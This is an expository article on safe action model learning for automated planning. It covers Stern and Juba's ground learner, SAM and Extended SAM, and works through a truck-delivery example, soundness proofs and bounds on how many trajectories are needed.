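# Safe action model learning and the guarantees for plans built on learned models

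## Planning with a learned model, and how it can fail

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out in advance which actions will take an agent from its present situation to a goal. The planner needs an action model, which describes when each action is possible and what it changes. Engineers usually write this model by hand. Safe action model learning instead builds it from records of past behaviour, and allows an action only where the records prove that the action will work. Stern and Juba (2017) introduced this approach in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*.

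### The planning problem

Classical planning is the basic form of the problem. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines its world as discrete, deterministic and fully observable, meaning that the world changes in separate steps, each action has one certain outcome, and the planner can observe every relevant fact. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for robot problems. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described each action by its name, preconditions and effects. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) set out the Planning Domain Definition Language for a planning competition. The language gave planners a common input format, with one part for the domain (the kinds of facts and actions that exist) and another for the particular problem.

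A delivery domain with one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C, is enough to show the parts. Stern and Juba use it, and Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give it these actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move(truck, from, to) | truck at *from* | truck at *to*; truck not at *from* |
| Load(package, truck, place) | truck at *place*; package at *place* | package on truck; package not at *place* |
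| Unload(package, truck, place) | truck at *place*; package on truck | package at *place*; package not on truck |

Seven facts, each true or false, describe this world: the truck is at A, at B or at C; the package is at A, at B, at C or on the truck. A literal is one of these facts or its negation, and a state is a set of literals, one for each fact. This notation allows 128 states, but only twelve are physically possible, because the truck has three possible positions and the package has four.

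The actions in the table are lifted, meaning they have parameters. Move(truck, A, B) is a ground action because it names particular objects. An agent can take a ground action in any state that contains all of the action's preconditions. The next state consists of the action's effects plus every literal of the old state that the effects do not contradict. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this rule of persistence in STRIPS to save labour. An earlier system, by Cordell Green, needed explicit axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves.

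Suppose the truck starts at A and the package at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. A planner using this model can find a four-step plan: drive from A to B, load, drive from B to C, unload. Each step's preconditions hold in the state before it, and the last state contains the goal.

### Learning the model from records

A model with three actions is easy to write by hand, but Juba and colleagues call writing one for a real application a "notoriously hard knowledge-engineering task". Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, count it among the main bottlenecks of model-based reasoning. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) still describes formulating planning problems as often manual and dependent on experts.

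Often, though, a human operator or another program is already steering the agent through the work that the planner is supposed to take over, and what happens can be logged. A trajectory is a record of an executed plan. It starts with the initial state, then lists each action followed by the state it led to. The four-step delivery yields a trajectory of five states and four actions.

Learners split trajectories into action triplets, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. In one triplet from the delivery, the truck and the package are both at B, the action is Load(package, truck, B), and the truck is then at B with the package aboard. In the setting that Juba and colleagues study, the trajectories may have different initial states, goals and objects from the new problem. They only have to come from the same domain, so that they obey the same real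 action model, which the learner never sees.

### Too permissive or too restrictive

A learned model can differ from the real one in two ways. It is too permissive if it allows an action where the action is impossible, or predicts an outcome that will not occur. Plans made with it may then stop partway or finish without reaching the goal. It is too restrictive if it forbids an action that is possible. This error does not make plans fail when they are executed, but the planner may find no plan for a problem that has one.

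In the delivery domain, learning from a single trajectory can make a model too restrictive. Stern and Juba first give their learner one trip from A through B to C. The truck drives from A to B only once, while the package is at B, so the learner makes "package at B" a precondition of that drive. If the package is instead at C and the goal is only to get the truck from A to B, no plan can be found with the learned model, even though the truck could make the drive. Stern and Juba's learner produces models that are only ever too restrictive, but a less cautious learner can produce a model that is too restrictive about one action and too permissive about another.

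The absence of these faults is called soundness and completeness. A plan is sound if an agent can execute it in the real domain and it reaches its goal. A planning method is sound if it returns only sound plans, and complete if it returns a plan whenever the problem has one. Aineto and Scala define both properties for models by comparing transitions, the triplets of state, action and next state that a model permits. A learned model is sound if its transitions are a subset of the real ones, and complete if they are a superset. Every plan that solves a problem in a sound model therefore also solves it in reality. A complete model permits every real solution, but it may also permit plans that fail in reality.

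A model can be sound without permitting any transitions. If every action has every literal as a precondition, including each fact and its negation, no state satisfies the preconditions. The model's set of transitions is then empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the model is sound. Aineto and Scala therefore rank one sound model above another if it permits all the same transitions and some more.

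Researchers often estimate soundness and completeness from a sample of states. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses up to 1,500 test states per domain to compare the next states that a learned model generates with the real ones. A run counts as sound if every next state it generates is real (a precision of 1), and as complete if it generates every real next state (a recall of 1). Perfect scores are good evidence about the tested states, but they do not guarantee that the model is correct in untested states, which a planner may well need.

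### Consistent models and safe models

The obvious requirement for a learned model is that it fit the data. Juba and colleagues call a model consistent with a set of trajectories if it meets three conditions on every action triplet: the state before the action contains all of the action's preconditions, the state after contains all of its effects, and every literal in the state after was either there before or is one of the effects. When the trajectories are accurate and show every fact, the real action model always meets these conditions, but so do many other models.

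Juba and colleagues show that consistency is a weak requirement, using a model that has the correct effects for Move, Load and Unload but no preconditions. This model is consistent with the delivery records. No state can violate a precondition, because there are none, and since the effects are correct, every predicted effect occurs and every observed change is explained. The model would also be consistent with any number of further successful deliveries. A record of a failed attempt to unload a package that was not on the truck would refute it, but a collection of successful executions contains no such record.

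A planner using this model follows the PDDL rules written by Ghallab and colleagues, under which an action without preconditions is always executable. With the truck at A, the package at B and C as the destination, the four-step plan still reaches the goal in the model, but so does the single action Unload(package, truck, C). The model then predicts that the package is at both B and C, because Unload only removes it from the truck. This is one of the 116 states that make no sense. In the real domain the truck is at A and empty, so the plan fails at its only step. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose this one over the real delivery, because the model's error makes it shorter.

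Juba and colleagues point out that several well-known learners offer no protection against this, including ARMS (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007, *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*), LOCM (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2013, *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*), and FAMA, which recasts learning as a planning problem. In the theory of FAMA, "soundness" means that the learner returns only consistent models, which does not guarantee anything about the plans.

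Safety compares the learned model with the real one, where consistency compares it with the data. In the notation of Juba and colleagues, write pre_M(a) for the preconditions of action a under model M, and a_M(s) for the state that M predicts after a in state s. A learned model M is safe with respect to the real model M* if, for every state s and every ground action a,

pre_M(a) ⊆ s → ( pre_M\*(a) ⊆ s and a_M(s) = a_M\*(s) ).

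If M allows an action in a state, the action must really be applicable there, and its real outcome must be exactly the one M predicts. Aineto and Scala call this property soundness. The formula sets no condition on the actions M forbids, so a safe model can be arbitrarily restrictive. The model without preconditions violates the formula because it allows the truck at A to unload at C.

The proof that every plan made with a safe model is sound takes two steps.

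1. Consider the plan's first action. The learned model allows it in the initial state, or the planner could not have used it. By the definition, the agent can really take it there, and the world then ends up in precisely the state that the model predicted.
2. Repeat the argument along the plan. Because the real state now equals the predicted one, the model's permission for the next action applies to the situation that the agent is really in. That action works too, and so does each one after it. The last real state is therefore the last predicted state, which contains the goal.

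This proof depends as much on the requirement that predictions be exact as on the requirement about preconditions. Suppose a model had every precondition right but omitted Move's effect that the truck is no longer at its starting place. After a drive from A to B, the model would predict that the truck was in both places, and would allow it to load a package at A after it had left. The proof makes no assumption about how the planner searches, so Stern and Juba can pass their learned model to any off-the-shelf classical planner.

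Read strictly, the formula that defines safety does not require a model to be consistent with the trajectories, although Juba and colleagues also write that a safe model is consistent by definition. A model that forbids every action is safe, yet it contradicts every trajectory that contains an action. Their algorithm, SAM (Safe Action Model) learning, produces models that are both safe and consistent, and a model needs both properties to be worth planning with.

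### Where a failed plan is unacceptable

Which kind of error matters more depends on the application, as Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*. If an agent can notice a failure, correct its model and plan again with little loss, it can learn from the failure. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results, relies on such trial and error.

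Stern and Juba consider the opposite case, using the example of a team of nano-bots that must find a medical target inside a human body and deliver a drug. Such machines probably lack the computing power to replan, and a failed delivery leaves the patient untreated. The agent cannot experiment either, because any untried action might fail. It must produce a sound plan for a new problem using only a set of trajectories from plans that succeeded. Stern and Juba call this task "safe model-free planning", where "model-free" means that the agent is not given the action model.

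Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, add autonomous vehicles, high-end robotics and medical treatment planning to the list of such cases. They also note that "safe" has other meanings elsewhere, and that in reinforcement learning it often means keeping some measure of the current state above a threshold. They use the word partly because a planner can impose such limits on the predicted states, once someone has specified them. If the predictions are exact, the limits will also hold during execution.

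The safe learner does not guarantee completeness. Stern and Juba argue that no finite number of trajectories is certain to reveal the whole real model, because an action that never occurs in them remains unknown, and an action that occurs in only a few kinds of state may keep preconditions in the learned model that it does not really have. With no trajectories, their learner allows no actions. They instead prove approximate completeness, which bounds how often a solvable problem will be left without a plan.

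## Learning ground actions from successful plans

Stern and Juba learn each ground action separately. In their version of the delivery domain, driving from A to B and driving from B to C are different actions, and the learner cannot use a record of one to learn about the other. They also describe states in a notation called SAS+, which replaces true-or-false facts with variables that each have exactly one value at a time. The delivery domain needs two variables, the truck's position (A, B or C) and the package's position (A, B, C or the truck). A literal is a variable with a value, such as "truck at A". This notation allows only the twelve physically possible states.

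### What the records prove about an action

Collect every action triplet ⟨s, a, s′⟩ that the trajectories contain for one action a. Together these triplets confine the real preconditions, pre(a), and the real effects, eff(a):

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The union and the intersections run over all the triplets for a, and s′ \ s is the set of literals that hold after the action but not before it.

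The agent successfully took the action in each state s, so each of those states contained every real precondition. A literal that is missing from any of them cannot be a precondition. The lower bound is the empty set because a model without preconditions is consistent with any record of successful actions.

The states before and after an action, s and s′, bound its effects from above and below. An effect always holds after the action, so a literal that is missing from any s′ is not an effect. A literal that is in s′ but not in s must be an effect, because under the rule of persistence only effects change the state. Stern and Juba credit these bounds to Xuemei Wang's 1994 and 1995 work on learning planning operators, and to *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008).

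Many models usually fit between the bounds. Aineto and Scala treat the set of all consistent models as a version space, a machine learning term for the hypotheses that the data have not eliminated. Stern and Juba choose the model in this set with the largest possible preconditions and the smallest possible effects. Walsh and Littman, whose agent may try actions and fail, make optimistic assumptions instead.

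In Juba and colleagues' later restatement of the algorithm, the learner starts with every literal as a precondition of each action and with no effects. For each triplet, it deletes any precondition that was not true before the action and adds to the effects any literal that the action newly made true. It needs only one pass over the records, in any order. An action that never occurs would keep contradictory preconditions, such as the truck being at A and at B, so no planner could use it. Stern and Juba leave such actions out of the model.

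A less cautious learner could not keep the same guarantee. Suppose every recorded drive from A to B took place with the package at B, but the learner also allowed the drive with the package at C. The records are equally consistent with the drive requiring the package to be at B, in which case a plan that used the drive with the package at C would fail. Someone who knows about trucks can rule out that requirement, but the learner has only the records.

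### Why a missed effect does no harm

Taking the largest set of preconditions is clearly cautious, but taking the smallest set of effects looks risky, because a safe model must predict outcomes exactly and the learner may omit an effect that the action has.

Suppose that loading the package at B also switches on a warning light, and that the light was already on at every recorded loading. The light never changes during these loadings, so the learner does not list "light on" as an effect. But because the light was on before every loading, the learner lists "light on" as a precondition. The model therefore forbids loading while the light is off, which is the only situation where the missing effect would cause a wrong prediction. If a later trajectory includes a loading that switches the light on, the learner uses that same triplet to remove the precondition and add the effect.

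The general proof follows this pattern. Let the learned model allow action a in some state s.

1. The state s contains all the learned preconditions. These include every real precondition, so the agent can really take the action in s.
2. Every learned effect is a change that someone observed, so it is also a real effect. The learned model and the real one agree on the variables that these effects set.
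3. Consider a real effect that the learner missed. It held after every recorded execution, and it never appeared as a change, so it also held before every one of them. It is therefore a learned precondition, and s already contains it. The real action leaves that variable as it was, which is what the learned model predicts.
4. A variable that the real action does not affect keeps its value in reality. It keeps it in the learned model too, because that model has no effects beyond the real ones.

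The two models therefore predict the same next state, so the learned model is safe. Stern and Juba's published proof omits the fourth case. They infer that a variable without a learned effect must appear among the learned preconditions. This is false for the package's location when the records show the truck making the same drive with the package in different places. The theorem still holds because persistence covers the missing case.

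The third step also shows that the learned model is conservative only in its preconditions. Any literal between the two bounds on the effects is already a learned precondition, so adding it to the effects would not change any prediction.

This proof does not use probability, so the model's safety does not depend on how many trajectories it was learned from or who chose them. It does assume that the records are accurate and complete and that the domain satisfies the assumptions of classical planning.

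### Three trips with the truck

Stern and Juba illustrate the learner with three trajectories. The first is the four-step delivery from B to C, which gives the model four actions. Loading at B and unloading at C are already exactly right, because their real preconditions mention both the truck and the package. Each of the two drives still has a needless precondition about the package, and the second trajectory removes both.

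The table below shows the learner's progress through the delivery and two more trips that show how this happens. On the second trip, the truck drives from A through B to C while the package stays at A. On the third, the truck starts at C beside the package, loads it, drives to A and unloads.

| Action | Learned preconditions after trip 1 | After trip 2 | After trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at A | truck at A |
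| Load at B | truck at B, package at B | the same | the same |
| Drive B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at B | truck at B |
| Unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | the same | the same |
| Load at C | unknown action | unknown action | truck at C, package at C |
| Drive C to A | unknown action | unknown action | truck at C, package on truck |
| Unload at A | unknown action | unknown action | truck at A, package on truck |

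Each precondition that disappears does so because one state lacked it. No statistics are involved, and a single counterexample is enough.

A planner using the learned model can also combine actions from different trips. Suppose the truck is at A and must bring a package there from C. None of the three trips solves this problem, but after the third, the planner can have the truck drive from A to B and on to C, load the package, drive to A and unload it. The safety guarantee ensures that this plan works, but not that it is the shortest. The truck could drive straight from A to C, but no trip includes that drive, so the model does not contain it.

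Five of the twelve ground actions are still unknown after the third trip. The drive from C to A still requires the package to be on board, so an empty truck at C cannot return to A in this model.

### How many trajectories are enough

Approximate completeness measures how often a learned model leaves a solvable problem without a plan. Stern and Juba assume a source that produces problems at random, each with an initial state, a goal and a trajectory that solves it. The learner receives m independent draws from this source, and the new problem comes from the same source. The learned model is approximately complete if, with probability at least 1−δ over the training data, it fails on at most a share ε of the solvable problems. The δ allows for the risk of an unrepresentative set of trajectories, and the ε allows for unusual problems that the model may fail to solve even after training on a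 good set.

The result holds for any distribution of trajectories, whether they come from a sophisticated planner, a human expert, or even an adversary who picks the least helpful solution to each problem. The learner does not need to know the goals of the recorded plans.

Let |A| be the number of ground actions, |X| the number of variables and d the largest number of values that any variable can take. Stern and Juba prove that this many trajectories suffice:

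m ≥ ((2 ln d) · |A| / ε) · ( |X| + log₂(2|A|/δ) )

The requirement grows linearly with the number of variables and only slightly faster than linearly with the number of actions. Related learning problems are much harder. Walsh and Littman show that an agent cannot efficiently learn general STRIPS actions from raw experience, although it can if the preconditions are small or if a teacher supplies solutions on demand. Stern and Juba's learner also starts from solutions, and its task is easier because the model only has to be good enough to plan with in most cases.

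The proof divides the permitted failures, ε, into two halves and gives each half to one way of failing.

The model may also lack an action entirely. An action is frequent here if a random trajectory contains it with probability at least ε/(2|A|). The chance that a given frequent action is absent from all m trajectories is at most (1 − ε/(2|A|))^m, and the theorem's value of m makes this less than δ/(2|A|). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |A| frequent actions, so the chance that any of them is absent is at most δ/2. Rare actions may well be missing, but by the same bound, the trajectory for a new problem uses one with probability at most |A| · ε/(2|A|) = ε/2.

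The model may also contain the action but with preconditions that are too strict. An assignment of preconditions to actions is too strict if, with probability above ε/2, a random trajectory uses a frequent action in a state where the assignment forbids it. The learner can end up with a given too-strict assignment only if none of the m training trajectories contains such a step, because a single one would have deleted the offending literal. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Stern and Juba count d^(|X|·|A|) possible assignments, and a union bound over them shows that the probability of learning any too-strict one is at most δ/2.

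With probability at least 1−δ, neither accident happens in training. A new problem comes with a solution trajectory that the planner never sees. The probability that this trajectory uses a rare action is at most ε/2, and the probability that it uses a frequent action in a state where the learned model forbids it is also at most ε/2. Otherwise, the trajectory is a valid plan in the learned model, so a planner that always finds a plan when one exists will find this plan or another.

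The count of possible preconditions is slightly too low. Each variable can have any of d values as a precondition, or none, so there are d+1 options. Replacing ln d with ln(d+1) in the formula fixes the argument in general.

The delivery domain has six drives, three loadings and three unloadings, so |A| is 12. It has two variables, each with up to four values. At ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 7,260 trajectories. Yet the learner could learn the entire real model from eighteen well-chosen steps: one for each loading and unloading, and two for each drive, with the package in a different place each time.

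Most of this gap arises because the guarantee must hold for every distribution. At these settings an action counts as frequent if it occurs in one trajectory out of 480, and the learner must be nearly certain to have seen all such actions. Some of the gap comes from slack in the formula, since just under 3,000 trajectories satisfy the proof's inequalities when they are applied directly with the corrected count. A real application may need far fewer trajectories than the theorem gives, so the theorem is best read as a statement about how the number grows.

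Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional trajectories than increasing coverage. Reducing δ tenfold, to 0.005, raises the requirement from 7,260 trajectories to about 9,470, while reducing ε tenfold raises it to about 72,600. Having ten places instead of three gives 110 ground actions and raises the requirement to about 149,000 trajectories, largely because each drive action must be learned separately. Lifted learning removes this need by sharing what it learns across objects.

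All these records must exist before the learner starts. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) argue that past interactions may not be available in realistic settings. Their agent gathers its own interactions, including failed ones.

### What "no plan found" means

So far we have assumed that every problem is solvable. In practice some are not, and the planner returns "no plan found" both for these and for solvable problems it fails to solve. Since the planner is sound, it never returns a plan for an unsolvable problem, and Stern and Juba conclude that it solves a random problem with probability at least μ(1−ε), where μ is the share of problems that are solvable.

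Someone who receives the answer "no plan found" will want to know how likely it is that a plan exists after all. If the planner misses the full share ε of solvable problems, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(solvable | no plan found) = εμ / (1 − (1−ε)μ).

The numerator is the probability of drawing a solvable problem and missing it, and the denominator is the probability of finding no plan. With ε at 0.05 and half of all problems solvable, a plan exists in about 5% of the cases where the planner finds none. This figure rises to 31% if 90% of problems are solvable, and to 83% if 99% are. The planner misses the same fraction of solvable problems in all three cases, but the share of unsolvable problems shrinks. When unsolvable problems are rare, failure to find a plan is not a reliable sign that none exists.

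An application may need to keep this probability below some limit γ. Stern and Juba solve the inequality for ε and print the condition ε ≤ γ(1−μ) / (μ(1+γ)), which they present as equivalent to the limit. The algebra gives a different sign. Multiplying out yields εμ ≤ γ(1−μ) + γεμ, and moving the last term to the left gives

ε ≤ γ(1−μ) / (μ(1−γ)).

The printed condition is stricter than this one, so following it still satisfies the limit but requires more data than necessary. In the delivery domain, with μ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the printed condition requires about 68,600 trajectories and the correct one about 62,100. Both are far above 7,260 because ε must now be below 0.006. As μ approaches 1, the required ε shrinks towards zero. If every problem is solvable, every "no plan found" is a mistake, however many trajectories are used.

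Planning is computationally hard, and the program or person that produced the trajectories may have run out of time or memory on some solvable problems, leaving no trajectories for them. Stern and Juba therefore reinterpret μ as the share of problems that the original planner could solve. The learned model is then guaranteed to solve nearly everything that planner could solve, but the guarantee does not cover the rest.

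Stern and Juba write that the remaining analysis carries over unchanged, which is true of the lower bound μ(1−ε), but the calculation with Bayes' rule needs more care. It assumed that the new planner never solves a problem outside the share μ, which was certain when those problems were unsolvable. Now some of them are solvable problems that the original planner failed to solve, and the new planner may solve a few by combining pieces of different trajectories. That would leave fewer such problems among the cases where it finds no plan, so the formula can understate the share of those cases that the original planner could have solved.

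## Learning actions with parameters: SAM and Extended SAM

After three trips between three places, Stern and Juba's learner still lacked five of the twelve ground actions. This problem is much worse in larger domains, because the number of ground actions per lifted action grows as a power of the number of objects, with the number of parameters as the exponent. With one truck and 100 places, there are 9,900 possible drives. The test problems of Juba and colleagues include a transport domain whose three lifted actions expand into as many as 3,600 ground actions.

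Collecting more records improves a ground model only for the objects that appear in them. In blocksworld, a standard test domain in which an agent stacks and unstacks blocks, a ground model learned with eight blocks cannot solve problems with nine, because it has no actions that involve the ninth block. SAM learning works on the lifted actions directly, so it can use a record of a drive action with one set of objects to learn about drive actions with other objects.

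### Literals about parameters

To generalise from a drive between two places, the learner must describe it without naming the places. Juba and colleagues do this with parameter-bound literals. A lifted fluent is a kind of fact with open slots, such as at(truck, location). Filling its slots with an action's parameters gives a parameter-bound fluent, and a parameter-bound literal is such a fluent or its negation. Move(truck, from, to) has four of these literals: the truck is at *from*, it is not at *from*, it is at *to*, and it is not at *to*. In the ground action Move(truck, A, B), "truck at *from*" becomes the ordinary literal "truck at A".

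None of the four mentions the package, because Move has no package parameter. The ground learner initially included "package at B" as a precondition of the drive from A to B and could drop it only after seeing a counterexample. SAM never considers that precondition, because in a lifted model an action's preconditions and effects can mention only its own parameters. The parameter list therefore supplies some of the knowledge about trucks that the ground learner lacked.

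The safety guarantee now depends on the parameter list being correct. If trucks could really leave B only with a package on board, Move's parameters could not express this, and SAM could learn a model that allows an empty truck to leave B. The records must also show which object fills which parameter. Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and other digital environments, and for places with reliable sensors, such as warehouses designed for robots.

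### The algorithm

Three inference rules connect an action triplet ⟨s, a, s′⟩ to the lifted action of which a is an instance:

- **Not a precondition.** If a parameter-bound literal, with the objects of a filled in, is missing from s, it is not a precondition.
- **Not an effect.** If it is missing from s′, it is not an effect.
- **An effect.** If a ground literal is in s′ but not in s, the matching parameter-bound literal is an effect.

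The rules restate, for lifted actions, the bounds that the ground learner uses. SAM applies them as follows.

1. List the lifted actions that occur anywhere in the trajectories, and leave all others out of the model.
2. Give each listed action no effects, and make every parameter-bound literal a precondition.
3. Take the triplets that contain an instance of the action, one at a time. For each remaining precondition, fill in the objects of that instance, and delete the precondition if the resulting literal is not in s.
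4. In the same triplet, find every literal that is in s′ but not in s. Replace each object in it with the parameter that the object fills, and add the result to the effects.
5. After the last triplet, return the remaining preconditions and the collected effects.

The learner needs no separate step to apply the rule about what is not an effect, because it starts with an empty set of effects and adds only observed changes. Juba and colleagues note that the learner can also take the literals that held before one recorded instance of the action as its starting preconditions, so it doesn't have to list contradictory ones.

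The running time grows linearly with the number of triplets and with the number of parameter-bound literals. The number of literals can become large only if fluents have many parameters. For example, an action with five parameters of one type and a fluent with three slots of that type give 5³ = 125 combinations. *Passive Algorithms*, a documentation page for the AMLGym library of action model learners, lists SAM as the library's method for fully observed trajectories.

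### What one drive teaches

Suppose the only record of a drive is Move(truck, A, B). The table follows Move's four parameter-bound literals through that step.

| Parameter-bound literal | In this step | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck at *from* | truck at A | true | false | remains a precondition |
| truck not at *from* | truck not at A | false | true | becomes an effect |
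| truck at *to* | truck at B | false | true | becomes an effect |
| truck not at *to* | truck not at B | true | false | remains a precondition |

Juba and colleagues describe the outcome as the real action model for Move, but strictly speaking it has one extra precondition, that the truck is not already at its destination. Because a truck is never in two places at once, this precondition will never be removed by any record and never prevents a drive.

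The learned action covers the drives from B to C and from C back to A, as well as drives between places that appear in no record. The four-step delivery also includes one loading and one unloading, and SAM learns the lifted action for each just as fully. It therefore learns the whole delivery domain from that single trip. In tests on twelve standard domains, SAM recovered the real model of each from at most two trajectories.

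The safety proof for ground actions also applies to actions with parameters. If SAM misses a real effect, that effect was true before every recorded instance of the action, whichever objects were involved, so it is still a precondition of the learned action.

### How many trajectories SAM needs

Juba and colleagues prove approximate completeness for SAM when the number of training trajectories satisfies

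m ≥ (1/ε) · ( 2 ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ) ).

S is the number of parameter-bound fluents, added up over all the lifted actions. To calculate it, write n(A, t) for the number of parameters of type t that action A has, and n(F, t) for the number of slots of type t in fluent F. Then

S = Σ_A Σ_F Π_t n(A, t)^n(F, t), with 0⁰ = 1.

The product is the number of ways to fill the fluent's slots with the action's parameters. It is zero when the fluent has a slot whose type matches none of the action's parameters.

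In the delivery domain, Juba and colleagues count two fluents, at(truck, location) and on(package, truck). Move's parameters can fill the arguments of the first in two ways, using *from* or *to* as the location, but cannot fill those of the second. The parameters of Load and Unload can each fill the arguments of both fluents in one way. These add up to S = 6, and with ε = δ = 0.05 the bound is 324 trajectories, as they report.

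However, their own list of preconditions also uses the package's location. A slot for a truck cannot hold a package, so at(package, location) must be a third fluent. Load and Unload can each fill its slots in one way, which makes S = 8 and raises the bound to about 412.

With the same ε and δ, Stern and Juba's theorem requires about 7,260 trajectories for three places and about 149,000 for ten. SAM's bound is 412 for any number of places, because S counts parameters, not objects.

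The failure rate may still vary with the size of the problem. A model that SAM learns from problems with eight blocks is safe to use with nine, since safety does not depend on where the training problems came from. But the limit ε applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. If that source never produces problems with nine blocks, the theorem does not limit how often the model will fail on them.

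The proof is shorter than the one for ground actions. A model is inadequate if, with probability above ε, a random trajectory contains a step that the model's preconditions forbid. An action missing from the model counts as always forbidden, so rare actions need no separate treatment. SAM can return a particular inadequate model only if none of the m training trajectories contains a forbidden step. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m < e^(−εm), which is at most δ/3^(2S) for the theorem's value of m.

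A parameter-bound fluent can appear as it is, appear negated, or be absent in an action's preconditions, and likewise in its effects, so there are at most 3^(2S) models. By the union bound, the probability that SAM learns an inadequate model is at most δ. If SAM learns an adequate model, the hidden solution to a new problem is a valid plan in that model with probability at least 1 − ε.

This count is larger than necessary. A model's preconditions alone determine whether it forbids a step, so the proof could ignore the effects. Counting only the possible preconditions, plus one option per action in case it never occurs in the records, reduces the number of trajectories from 412 to about 240.

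### The strongest model that the records justify

SAM may forbid actions that are possible, which raises the question of whether a better learner could safely allow more of them. Juba and colleagues compare models by strength. Model M is at least as strong as model M′ if every trajectory consistent with M′ is also consistent with M. Any problem a planner can solve with M′ then also has a solution in M.

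Their proof supports the version of the result in their introduction, that the learned model is at least as strong as any model that "can be proven safe with the given trajectories". Their theorem makes the broader claim that it is at least as strong as any model that is safe and consistent with the trajectories. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the real model is safe with respect to itself and consistent with accurate records, and it often allows more than the learned one.

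A learner that guarantees safety in every world compatible with its records cannot allow an action in a state where SAM forbids it. SAM forbids the action because the state lacks a literal that was true before every recorded instance of the action. Adding that literal to the action's preconditions in the real model produces a new model that fits the records just as well, so the records are also compatible with a world where the new model is correct. In that world, the action fails in that state, and any learned model that allows it there is unsafe.

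Juba and colleagues prove the strength theorem for both SAM and the ground learner, but SAM allows far more actions from the same records. It has to account for fewer possible worlds, which leaves fewer reasons to forbid an action. For example, the ground learner has to account for a world in which the drive from A to B requires the package to be at B. SAM does not, because no lifted model with these parameters describes such a world.

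Aineto and Scala derive the same model using version spaces, and their results also apply to lifted actions. SAM's preconditions are the most pessimistic hypothesis that fits the records. An action has at most one such hypothesis, though it can have several equally optimistic hypotheses. Aineto and Scala's update rules also imply that accurate records of failed attempts would not help SAM, because the most pessimistic hypothesis already rules out an action in any state where it failed.

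Mordoch, Karat and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* that, in the worst case, no other safe learner could reduce the number of trajectories needed by more than a constant factor. Their theorem covers teams of agents, but applying it to a single agent gives a lower bound on the number of trajectories for ordinary planning.

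The constructed domains have two kinds of facts, flags and markers. Every action switches on all the flags and one marker that belongs to that action alone. A problem starts with a single flag off and all the markers off. The goal is to have all the flags and one particular marker on, with the other markers still off, so only one action solves the problem. If this action never switches on that flag in the records, a model in which the action leaves the flag unchanged also fits them, so no safe learner can assume that the action will switch it on.

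The learner thus needs a separate record for nearly every pair of an action and a flag. Mordoch and colleagues also make most of the problems trivial, with an empty goal, so that only a share 4ε of the trajectories contain any information. The number of trajectories required then grows in proportion to

(1/ε) · ( N_F · N_A + log(1/δ) ),

where N_F is the number of fluents and N_A the number of actions. Without parameters, SAM's S is exactly N_F · N_A, so SAM's bound grows at the same rate.

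### When two parameters name the same object

SAM's fourth step replaces each object in a changed literal with the parameter it fills. This works only if the object fills a single parameter. Juba and colleagues therefore assume injective binding, meaning that each parameter of an action takes a different object. The assumption applies to the new plan as well as the records.

Suppose A(x, y) is an operation on two valves, and L(x) means that valve x is open. The log contains A(o, o), with the same valve as both arguments. Valve o was closed before the operation and open after it. Another entry shows the same operation on an open valve, which stayed open. Together, the two entries rule out every precondition about the valves, because the operation worked on both a closed valve and an open one.

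The effect is less clear because, with o in both positions, opening the first valve, the second valve or both looks the same. If an agent applies A to two different closed valves, o₁ and o₂, the records do not determine which will open, so a safe model must forbid this use of A. It can allow A on two different valves only if both are already open, because then all three possibilities lead to the same state.

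One more observation can show which valve A opens. Suppose someone applies A(o₁, o₂) when o₁ is open and o₂ is closed, and nothing changes. SAM learns no effect from this triplet, since it learns effects only from changes. But o₂ is still closed afterwards, so A does not open its second valve. Valve o did open in the earlier record, so A must open its first valve.

An engineer who writes a domain by hand can often avoid such cases by formulating the actions differently, but a learner has to accept the formulation in its records. Juba and colleagues argue that injective binding suits most current planning benchmarks, where an action has no interesting effect when two of its parameters name the same object, as in a drive from A to A. Later work often keeps the assumption. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026), which learns from images, takes its definition of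 parameter binding from SAM and requires every binding to be injective. Mordoch and colleagues also assume injective binding in their work on teams.

### Extended SAM

Extended SAM, or E-SAM, handles records in which one object fills several parameters. It learns preconditions as SAM does, because they cause no ambiguity. If valve o is closed when A(o, o) succeeds, neither L(x) nor L(y) can be a precondition, so E-SAM deletes both.

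For effects, E-SAM keeps a list of logical clauses for each action. The first operation on valve o yields a clause with two alternatives:

L(x) is an effect, or L(y) is an effect.

The rule about what is not an effect, which SAM did not need, now does some work. The operation that left o₂ closed adds the clause

L(y) is not an effect.

E-SAM then simplifies the list by unit propagation. When a clause contains a single statement, E-SAM treats that statement as true and deletes any alternative in other clauses that contradicts it. Here this removes the second alternative from the first clause, which leaves "L(x) is an effect". Juba and colleagues prove that unit propagation simplifies these lists completely, because every clause with several alternatives contains only positive statements and each negative statement is its own clause.

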